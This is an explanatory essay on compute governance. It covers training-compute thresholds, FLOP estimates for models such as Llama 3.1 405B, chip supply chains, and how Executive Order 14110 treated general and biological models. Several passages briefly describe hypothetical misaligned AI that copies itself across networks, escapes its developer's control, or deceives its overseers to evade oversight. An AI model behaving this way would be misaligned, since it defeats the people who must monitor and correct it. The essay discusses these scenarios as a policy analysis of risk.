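# Compute governance and whether it depends on AI having goals

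## Training compute, thresholds and the two kinds of risk

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power, or "compute", which means both the chips that train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. Some laws set a threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer must, for example, report a model to a regulator or test it for dangers. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to particular countries. Some proposals would track chips after they are sold or ban the largest training projects.

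Advocates of compute controls disagree about where the harm would come from. Some expect it to come from humans, such as a terrorist group or hostile state using a capable model, while others expect it to come from the models themselves, which might pursue goals that nobody gave them. Advocates often argue that the controls address both risks, so lawmakers can adopt them without first deciding whether AI systems have goals.

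### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. Training finds good values for them. To train a language model, a computer feeds it text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Developers do this over trillions of tokens in a first stage called pre-training. A second stage, post-training, usually takes much less compute and turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of post-training that Meta carried out on its models using human feedback.

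Running the finished model is called inference. The computer passes a user's question through the parameters, which stay fixed, to produce an answer. One answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but models produce so many answers that inference already used most AI compute by early 2024, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, though, and anyone who has the file of parameters can make more copies.

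Regulators have focused on training in large part because training a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time, happens once and requires computing hardware on an industrial scale. After a developer publishes the model's parameters, or a thief steals them, no authority can find every computer that runs them.

### Counting FLOP

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

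Nobody has to watch the chips to estimate the total for a language model. A rule of thumb needs only two numbers, the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting the operations for one parameter as the model processes one token. While the model produces its guess, the computer multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The computer then works backward from the error. This takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six, because it has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives this derivation. The estimate goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which leaves out some smaller amounts of computation that depend on the length of the text.

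Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example, because Meta published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which puts the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a 2023 US executive order. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the European threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion. A single A100 running at full speed would need roughly 3,900 years to train the model.

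Another way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the fraction of peak speed they achieve in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, put that fraction at 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of peak, those chips would take about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a normal length for a large training run. The two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when outsiders must guess some inputs.

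The hardware method has a practical advantage for regulators because a cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model's design or the size of its dataset. The parameter method requires the developer to disclose both, and many companies treat them as secrets. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method mainly for practical reasons like this.

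The rule of thumb slightly underestimates the Llama total because it leaves out the computation that relates each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. When Erben and colleagues included this computation, the total rose by about 6 per cent, to 4.06 × 10^25. Some newer designs, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters on any given token, so N should count only the active ones.

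Researchers agree less about which stages to include in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually adds around 1 per cent, and the largest addition they knew of among big models was about 14 per cent. Erben and colleagues, who also include Heim, would by default count every operation that directly updates the parameters of the released model. The choice hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeds the European threshold either way. But Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If that's right, a stage that adds very little compute can greatly improve a model's abilities, and neither way of counting captures this well.

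### What the number stands for

Legislators use FLOP as a proxy for risk, and the connection between the two has several steps. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with greater ability at useful tasks. Greater ability tends to go with greater risk, partly because a capable model can do more damage and partly because more people will rely on it. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk even though they favour thresholds. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would base the developer's further obligations on tests of the model itself.

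A training compute threshold can miss dangerous specialised models. According to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Llama 3.1 405B took several hundred times more. A dangerous specialised model trained with as little compute as AlphaFold 2 would fall below any threshold aimed at large general-purpose models, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models.

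The filter also catches different models from year to year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 13 times the Llama figure. Algorithms are also becoming more efficient, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability.

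### Why compute is governable at all

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Compute is the only one that consists of heavy equipment, and most of the case for governing it depends on this.

Large installations are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and need permits and power connections. Epoch AI keeps a public list of AI data centres, compiled from satellite images and permit records. As of November 2026, the largest on the list was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s.

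Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not what it is computing. If Colossus 2 could work as a single machine at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would complete the whole Llama 3.1 405B training run in under 18 hours, and a regulator couldn't tell this from a day of answering customers' questions by looking at satellite images. The regulator would need reports from the operator, which raises questions of privacy and commercial secrecy. A determined government might also hide a data centre underground.

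Authorities can also withhold chips. Whoever physically holds a chip decides who uses it and can shut it off, and a chip running one job can't run another at the same time. Authorities can't withhold algorithms or data in this way once someone has posted them online, because anyone can copy them for free and nobody can recall the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

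Officials can also count chips, look up each type's speed and memory, and add up what a company owns. They have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

Finally, the supply chain is extremely concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre chip generations, and essentially all of the capacity for the specialised packaging (CoWoS) that joins a processor to its memory. The memory comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 per cent of both the packaging and the memory in 2025, by value. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft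 and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government that can regulate a dozen or so companies can therefore reach most of the market, provided those companies fall under its jurisdiction or that of its allies.

The literature making this case is small, and Lennart Heim wrote or co-wrote four of the works discussed here. Several of the nineteen authors of Sastry and colleagues' paper worked at OpenAI, which such rules would regulate. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise this themselves and call suspicion about it healthy. They also warn that the same controls could help authoritarian governments or entrench the firms that already hold the chips. The physical facts are easy enough to check, though, and the concentration figures come from a separate organisation.

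### Misuse, misalignment and goals

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. For example, someone who wants to start an epidemic might get useful help from a model in designing a new pathogen. The system does what the user wants, and the fault lies with the user.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company runs a new model on its own servers, and the model starts breaking into other networks and copying itself onto them, like a computer worm, to pursue a goal that nobody at the company chose. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Sastry and colleagues use versions of this example and one about a pathogen design to argue that rules on how companies deploy models come too late for the worst cases. A pathogen design can spread far beyond the conversation that produced it, and the self-copying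 model could spread before the company has released anything.

Unlike the first example, the second seems to require a goal-directed system, one whose behaviour is best explained by aims that it pursues across varied situations. A chess program is a simple case. Whatever its opponent plays, the best way to predict its reply is to assume that it is trying to win.

Whether today's general-purpose models are goal-directed in this sense is disputed. Those who think they are, or soon will be, point out that companies increasingly reward models for completing long tasks. If a system keeps finding new ways to reach the same result when something blocks the old one, the easiest way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it has an aim. Training may also instil a somewhat different aim from the one the developer intended. Sceptics reply that a language model has learned to continue text written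 by people, who have goals, so its output will look purposeful whether or not the model has any. They think the apparent aim comes from the prompt and the training examples, and shifts too easily with the wording to count as the model's own.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers, defines misaligned systems as ones with goals that conflict with people's intentions. According to ASIS International's summary of the report, some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about. The report classes such cases as malfunctions, which Inside Privacy describes as systems failing or operating outside their intended parameters. This broader category is less contentious, because someone who doubts that AI has goals can still accept that a model might malfunction. But they would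 expect different malfunctions, and probably wouldn't expect a model to resist correction.

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, whether or not it has goals. But a compute threshold is only useful if the models above it are the ones to worry about and the duties it triggers reduce the danger. Does a threshold meet these conditions equally well whether or not AI systems have goals?

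## Why controls on compute are said to work whether or not AI has goals

Proponents argue that more training compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm whether people misuse them or they pursue goals of their own. On either view, the models to worry about are mostly the ones with the largest training runs. Governments can control the chips those runs need, so they can start regulating now and leave the question of goals to researchers.

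This form of the argument is a reconstruction from several works. Heim and Koessler come closest to stating it directly when they write that more capable models may pose greater risks if people misuse them or if the models pursue misaligned objectives. Either risk would be enough to support their case for a threshold. Sastry and colleagues also list biological weapons, mass surveillance and deliberate harm by misaligned AI together as reasons to govern the technology. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes a passage of the 2023 US executive order that likewise lists weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control together.

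Most law punishes people or makes them pay compensation after harm occurs. Heim and colleagues think this is fine for most harms from AI, but that governments should act beforehand when the harm would be so large that nobody could pay for it. They would reserve compute controls for these cases. Examples include an engineered pandemic, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control and does damage on a similar scale.

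### What governments could do with compute

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Most developers rent their chips, so a government could require cloud companies to check who their large customers are, as banks do, and to report very large jobs. The companies could do this without reading anyone's data, because they already know how many chips a customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. According to Heim and colleagues, a cluster that answers users' questions needs constant traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. Traffic data would therefore help show what a data centre is computing, which satellite images can't.

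The same report is useful to both groups. People who fear misuse learn which companies will soon hold a model that could help an attacker, and people who fear misalignment learn that a new, untested system is coming. The reports also create a risk for both groups, because the office that collects them becomes an obvious target for spies. Sastry and colleagues worry that leaked reports could help rivals catch up, which would undermine the purpose of collecting them.

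Allocation means influencing who gets chips. Export controls are the best-known example, but a government could also subsidise research on defences, give universities access to large clusters, or buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to change the overall pace of AI progress. The two groups start to want different things here. For those worried about a hostile state, it makes sense to keep chips away from that state and let trusted companies have as many as they like. Slowing everyone down looks more attractive to those worried about the model itself, because even a trustworthy owner can lose control of it.

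Chip manufacturers could help enforce rules on AI development by limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could run models but not assemble a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues say that suitable chips don't exist yet. They also describe a more speculative scheme, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons, in which several parties hold cryptographic keys to a training run and it can't begin until enough of them approve. This scheme makes most sense to someone who thinks that the training run itself is dangerous, or that nobody will be able to contain the result.

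Sastry and colleagues don't recommend this whole list. They say that they differ significantly on which of the measures are desirable, if any, and that whether a measure does more good than harm could depend on subtle details of its design. So even in the fullest statement of the case for compute governance, the agreement is mainly about what compute makes possible.

### Trigger, reasons and duty

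Someone who says that compute controls don't depend on AI having goals could mean any of three things, and they aren't equally plausible.

One reason given is that the trigger for controls on compute doesn't mention goals. This is true because of how the trigger is defined, but it would be equally true of a rule for every AI company with more than 500 employees, so it is only weak support for the controls.

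Another claim is that people who fear misuse and people who fear AI pursuing its own goals both have good reasons to want a training-compute threshold as the trigger for controls. This holds as long as the models each group considers most dangerous are the ones trained with the most compute, which could change. The clearest exception is a small specialised model that falls below the threshold. If it designs proteins, it might help someone make a toxin, so people who fear misuse have reason to want it covered. People who fear AI's own goals have less reason to, because it's hard to imagine such a model plotting to escape from its developer's servers.

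More efficient algorithms could also lead the two sets of reasons to support different compute thresholds. Heim and colleagues say that the damage to compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter. If the advantage lies in having the best model, large training runs will remain the ones to watch as long as more compute keeps producing more capable models. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job, and such a model takes less compute to train every year. Someone who fears misuse therefore has a reason to keep lowering the threshold, while someone who mainly fears unexpected harm from an unfamiliar system might let it rise as experience with smaller models grows.

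The last and most doubtful reading is that both groups want developers to have the same duty once a model crosses the threshold. The law might require the developer to submit a form, run tests, wait for permission or stop. Which of these seems reasonable depends a lot on what you think might go wrong.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a result, and perhaps on some modest reasons for it, without settling the deeper theory. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because ecosystems might become unstable, and others because an obscure plant might contain a medicine, but they can all vote for the same law. People can also agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense, and that it applies to a driver called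 Jones, without much of a theory of criminal punishment.

Sunstein thinks no legal system could work without such agreements, since judges have limited time and disagree deeply. These agreements also make losing easier to bear, because the losers lose a case without having their whole view of the world rejected.

But Sunstein also describes a different kind of agreement, in which people share a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. Many Americans, for example, favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Legislators could often create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "reasonable" or "feasible" and leaving others to decide what that meant.

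"Governments should regulate compute" is an agreement of this looser sort. "Developers must notify the government before any training run above 10^26 FLOP" is much more like the speed limit, since a company can obey it and an official can enforce it without any opinion about whether AI has goals. Asking the two groups about the second statement is a better test of whether they really agree.

Even a speed limit can hide a disagreement, though. If one driver supports the limit because it prevents deaths and another because it saves petrol, they have nothing to argue about until someone proposes an exemption for electric cars. The same could happen with a compute threshold if a bill exempted models that a company uses only internally. That exemption might look sensible to someone who worries about malicious customers, and reckless to someone who worries about the model. Sunstein also makes the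 more basic point that agreement doesn't make a rule good. A law that bans people under twenty from working would be bad even if everyone agreed on what it meant.

### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler address the problem of duties by giving the threshold a limited role. They split the design of a regulation into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure, where to set the threshold, and what to require of models above it. Compute is the thing to measure, but they think it shouldn't determine what to require.

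Heim and Koessler's principle is that a crude measure should trigger mild requirements. A developer that crosses the compute threshold should notify the regulator, test the model and assess the risks, and costly restrictions should wait for the results. Heim and Koessler allow some precautions from the start, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They also think that a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold, other things being equal.

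Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a set level before it carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a threshold can be a sensible starting point even if platforms just below it can also cause harm.

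A filter of this kind is probably the best hope for keeping both groups on board, because a duty to notify and test is about as neutral as a duty can be. However, the tests have to look for something, and somebody has to decide which results are bad enough to act on. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold that could be involved:

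- A compute threshold only picks out models for a closer look.
- A capability threshold is something that a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. It is the main trigger for extra safety measures, which could include a pause.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a rule might say that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

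Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Koessler and colleagues think thresholds like these would ideally guide decisions about AI, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough. For now, they want companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

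A regulator can set a compute threshold without deciding whether AI has goals. The question returns with a capability threshold, which has to name particular abilities. The company policies that Koessler and colleagues reviewed covered autonomy as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Someone who doubts that AI has goals might still accept a test for autonomy, since criminals could use a system that works for days without supervision, but would probably give it less weight.

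A risk threshold requires a probability estimate. An analyst can estimate the probability of misuse by asking how many people want to carry out an attack, how easily they could get the materials, and whether existing defences would stop them. Estimating the probability that a model will evade human control requires judging whether it would try. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators must choose which risk scenarios to cover before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

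The filter postpones the disagreement until the developer has test results, which might help resolve it. But postponing works only if it's safe to wait until the model exists.

### Whether testing can wait until training ends

Some people think it isn't safe to wait until the end of training to test a model, because a partly trained model might already be able to do damage. *Compute Thresholds*, a 2023 proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, is about the risk of a "lab leak" during an AI training run, like a virus escaping from a laboratory while scientists are still studying it.

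Davidad would set two thresholds. Above the lower Frontier threshold, state or international inspectors would have to be present during training. They would test the model for dangerous abilities at various points, using a fixed share of the run's compute, and could pause the run if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer could appeal. Above the higher Horizon threshold, training would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board and all the participating governments' representatives approved an exception.

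Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that ending a pause wouldn't cause a sudden jump in capabilities. The expert board could also lower them quickly if someone discovered a way to train models with less compute.

For misuse, by contrast, davidad accepts that models below the Frontier threshold can safely be tested after training, provided that nobody connects their outputs to people or to vulnerable computer systems before the tests. This distinction is reasonable if you think that misuse requires someone with access to the model. A thief could still steal a half-trained model, so people who fear misuse have a reason to want good security during training, but much less reason to want an inspector with the power to stop training.

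The disagreement extends to which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Davidad would count all the compute in a model's ancestry since September 2021, including earlier models that it builds on and models that may have generated some of its training data. Suppose that a base model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and two rounds of fine-tuning added 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler's total would be 9 × 10^25 and Davidad's 1.02 × 10^26, so the model would exceed a threshold of 10^26 only by Davidad's count.

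### An illustration with one model

An invented case shows where the demands differ. A developer plans to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, in a country with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The run will take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so everyone agrees that the rule applies. On 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, training will last about 87 days and pass the threshold on day 29. Alice fears misuse and doubts that AI systems have goals, while Bea fears misalignment. Most people hold a mixture of these views.

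Alice is happy for a training run to begin once the developer has notified the government and protected the parameters from theft. Bea also wants inspectors to test the model at intervals during the run, and a plan for what happens if a test goes badly. If the tests used 1 per cent of the compute, they would take about 21 hours on the full cluster. Alice doesn't see what the tests would achieve, since nobody outside the company can use the model yet.

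Alice and Bea differ most when training ends and the company wants to use the model internally. Alice sees a few thousand known employees, whom the company can vet and whose use it can log. For Bea, this may be the most dangerous moment. Sastry and colleagues point out that a model inside its developer's own systems may have easier access to private code and data, including its own parameters. The company might well use it to work on the software that trains the next model. So before anyone uses it for real work, Bea wants tests of whether it deceives its overseers and tight limits on what it can access.

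Alice cares most about the release stage. She wants to know whether the model gives a novice real help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards hold up when people try to get around them. She may oppose publishing the parameters because users could then remove the safeguards. Bea may oppose it too, but because nobody could shut down all the copies. Most of what Bea asked for should already have happened before release.

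Suppose the legislature passes a law requiring tests before release. Alice gets nearly everything she wanted. Bea gets a test that comes months too late, and she might reasonably wonder whether this law will make the next law harder to pass. If the law instead puts inspectors in the data centre from the first day of training, Bea is satisfied and Alice thinks the inspections are a waste of time. Both laws use the same threshold and cover the same model.

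### The case for resilience instead

Alice wants a compute threshold, but some people who take misuse seriously don't want to restrict access to AI at all. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

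They think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing use from a fraudulent one, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Similarly, they would tackle bioterrorism by controlling dangerous materials and equipment. They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation in their sense includes export controls on chips, licences to build models, and bans on publishing model parameters.

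They argue that governments would need harsher and harsher measures to enforce nonproliferation, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that fewer companies would make models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product that relied on it, much as worms once spread through computers that all ran Windows. If a model leaked anyway, a society that had counted on containment would have few other defences.

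Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against one kind of risk can make the other worse, which directly challenges the idea that one set of controls serves both groups. Central control might help contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates power, which they consider a serious danger. They say that making AI widely available strengthens defenders against ordinary threats, but admit that it might also release an uncontrollable system. They don't expect a compromise between the two approaches to work.

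But their objection doesn't apply to every compute-based policy. They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and say these would help however AI develops. A compute threshold that triggers a public safety report fits fairly well with these measures, but one that triggers a licensing requirement is the kind of policy they oppose, even if both are set at the same number of FLOP.

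The journalist Derek Thompson has argued against Kapoor and Narayanan that AI, unlike earlier technologies, develops abilities that surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. They reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) by asking whether supporters of restrictions would go on to require approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers can travel. They call export controls on chips "a modest intervention" but consider them a weak defence against misuse, because the public can use models at most a few months behind the best ones.

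Much of this depends on whether AI has a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan say it has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues think advanced chips come close, and compare controls on them to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which regulates the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. Each side seems right about a different stage, because chips are a bottleneck for training a frontier model but much less of one for running a model whose parameters are public.

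Controls on training, then, mostly delay misuse. A few months could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies use them to fix their software, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders a useful head start. They are surely right that the delay is worth little if nobody uses it. Someone who fears misalignment would want the extra months for finding out whether the next model is safe to build, which they can't learn from fixing a hospital's software.

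Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is illegitimate for a government to restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it should prefer policies that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be false. The argument that compute controls work whether or not AI has goals looks like an attempt to meet this standard. It arguably succeeds for a duty to report. A duty to halt a training run is harder to defend to someone who rejects the idea of misalignment, because there are few other reasons to stop before release.

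Resilience can also be defended whether or not AI has goals. Narayanan and Kapoor say that stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure would help against misaligned systems as well as human attackers. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects their view of AI but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders mustn't slow down while attackers speed up. This too is an incompletely theorized agreement, and it favours resilience, the rival to compute controls. Advocates of compute controls therefore can't rely on neutrality about goals, and have to show that restricting or monitoring compute prevents harm that better defences would miss.

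## The 2023 US executive order and its lower threshold for biological models

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first real-world compute threshold came in the US *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. It set a general threshold of 10^26 operations, which suited both people who feared misuse and people who feared misalignment. It also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, and this lower threshold is hard to justify without appealing to misuse.

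### Three dangers in one definition

The order was aimed at "dual-use foundation models". To count as one, a model had to learn from broad data, work across a wide range of contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters. It also had to be very good, or easy to modify so that it became very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of how a model might do this:

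- making it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The first two are mostly about misuse, and the last is the usual worry about misalignment. Even a sceptic about AI goals could accept the last one, because it doesn't mention goals or specify whether the model or a person using it does the evading. Elsewhere the order uses an existing statute's definition of AI, in which AI systems work towards "human-defined objectives". Read literally, that definition leaves little room for a system with objectives of its own, but the order still lists deception as a danger.

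A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. This makes sense on either view, since users can sometimes get around safeguards, and safeguards aimed at users wouldn't restrain a model that caused harm on its own.

A model's technical specifications don't show whether it is good at deception, so the definition alone would have been hard to enforce. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to set measurable conditions and supplied interim numerical thresholds.

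| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A peak of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The cluster threshold is a speed, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips, while the other two are totals. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B fell well short of it, but at 40 per cent of their peak speed they could have trained a model past 10^26 operations in about six months. The government therefore needed the model threshold to catch projects on slower clusters.

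### What developers had to report

Developers of models above either threshold had to describe their current and planned training, and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's parameters, how they kept those parameters secure, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on testing, developers had to include the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

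This list also covers both misuse and misalignment. Alice, who fears misuse, would have been glad that the government was checking how well companies guarded their parameters. Bea, who fears misalignment, would have been glad that it heard about training runs in advance. But the reporting section didn't require anyone to run the tests, ask for permission or stop training, so it gave neither of them a way to prevent a dangerous run. That the duty was so mild is probably much of the reason one order could satisfy both.

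A separate provision, concerned only with misuse, used the same 10^26 figure. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for malicious hacking. Until the department chose a better test, a model would count if training it took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the order's threshold for clusters.

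The department also had its own defence reasons for the reporting duty. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. When the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it first argued that military suppliers would need these models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know which companies could build them, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable them. The bureau mentioned hostile states and other attackers last. An official could support the reporting duty on these defence grounds without thinking that AI was unusually dangerous.

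The proposal would have required companies to report quarterly on their activities and their plans for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau had already sent a mandatory survey to known developers in January 2024. The bureau also asked for comments on a revised cluster definition, which raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the reference to a single data centre. It left biological models for "a separate survey". AGORA (2024), an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed the proposal as unfinished in mid-November 2024, two months before the revocation.

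### A threshold that only misuse explains

A biological sequence model works much like a language model, but learns from strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of proteins or DNA. By learning which patterns occur in nature, it can help researchers predict a protein's shape or design a new enzyme. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that chatbots might help novices do what experts already can, while some biological tools might extend what experts can do. GovAI warns that rules written for chatbots may have little effect on these tools, partly because such rules apply only to models trained with very large amounts of compute.

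The order was evidently written with this problem in mind. A separate section on AI and weapons of mass destruction focused particularly on biology and described the risk throughout as one of AI "being misused". The order also commissioned a study of models trained on biological data and a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

Bea might also have wanted the lower threshold, but at most as a second line of defence. She might worry that a misaligned general-purpose system would use a protein model as a tool, just as a human attacker might. But she would worry about the general-purpose system first, and the other threshold already covered that. For Alice, the biological threshold closes an obvious gap.

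The lower threshold also fits awkwardly with the rest of the order. A model trained only on protein sequences doesn't obviously meet the definition, which required training on "broad data" and applicability in "a wide range of contexts", although the interim rule applied to "any model" above the compute thresholds. Developers of biological models also had the same reporting duties as other developers. In principle, the developer of a protein model had to report any test results about self-replicating software, which it would have had no reason to test for.

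### Which biological models crossed the line

Few models were anywhere near the threshold when Biden signed the order. The main exception in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research. It has 100 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives:

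6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

One biological model was trained with six times the compute threshold set by the order. More than a dozen others were below the threshold but within a factor of ten of it, including Meta's ESM2-15B, which took at least 10^22 FLOP. AlphaFold 2 was also below the threshold.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is a later and larger example. It was trained on DNA from organisms across all domains of life, with each DNA letter counted as one token. Its bigger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2's design differs from that of a standard language model, which makes the estimate less certain, but it is about 22 times the biological threshold, so even a large error would be unlikely to put the run below it. The general threshold is about 45 times higher than the estimate,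 so only the biological threshold could have covered the run.

Even then, the Arc Institute might not have had to report, because it is a nonprofit and the order required only "companies" to report models. The order's requirement to report clusters also covered individuals and "other organizations or entities". The bureau's later proposal refers to "covered U.S. persons", perhaps to close this gap. The gap matters because universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models*.

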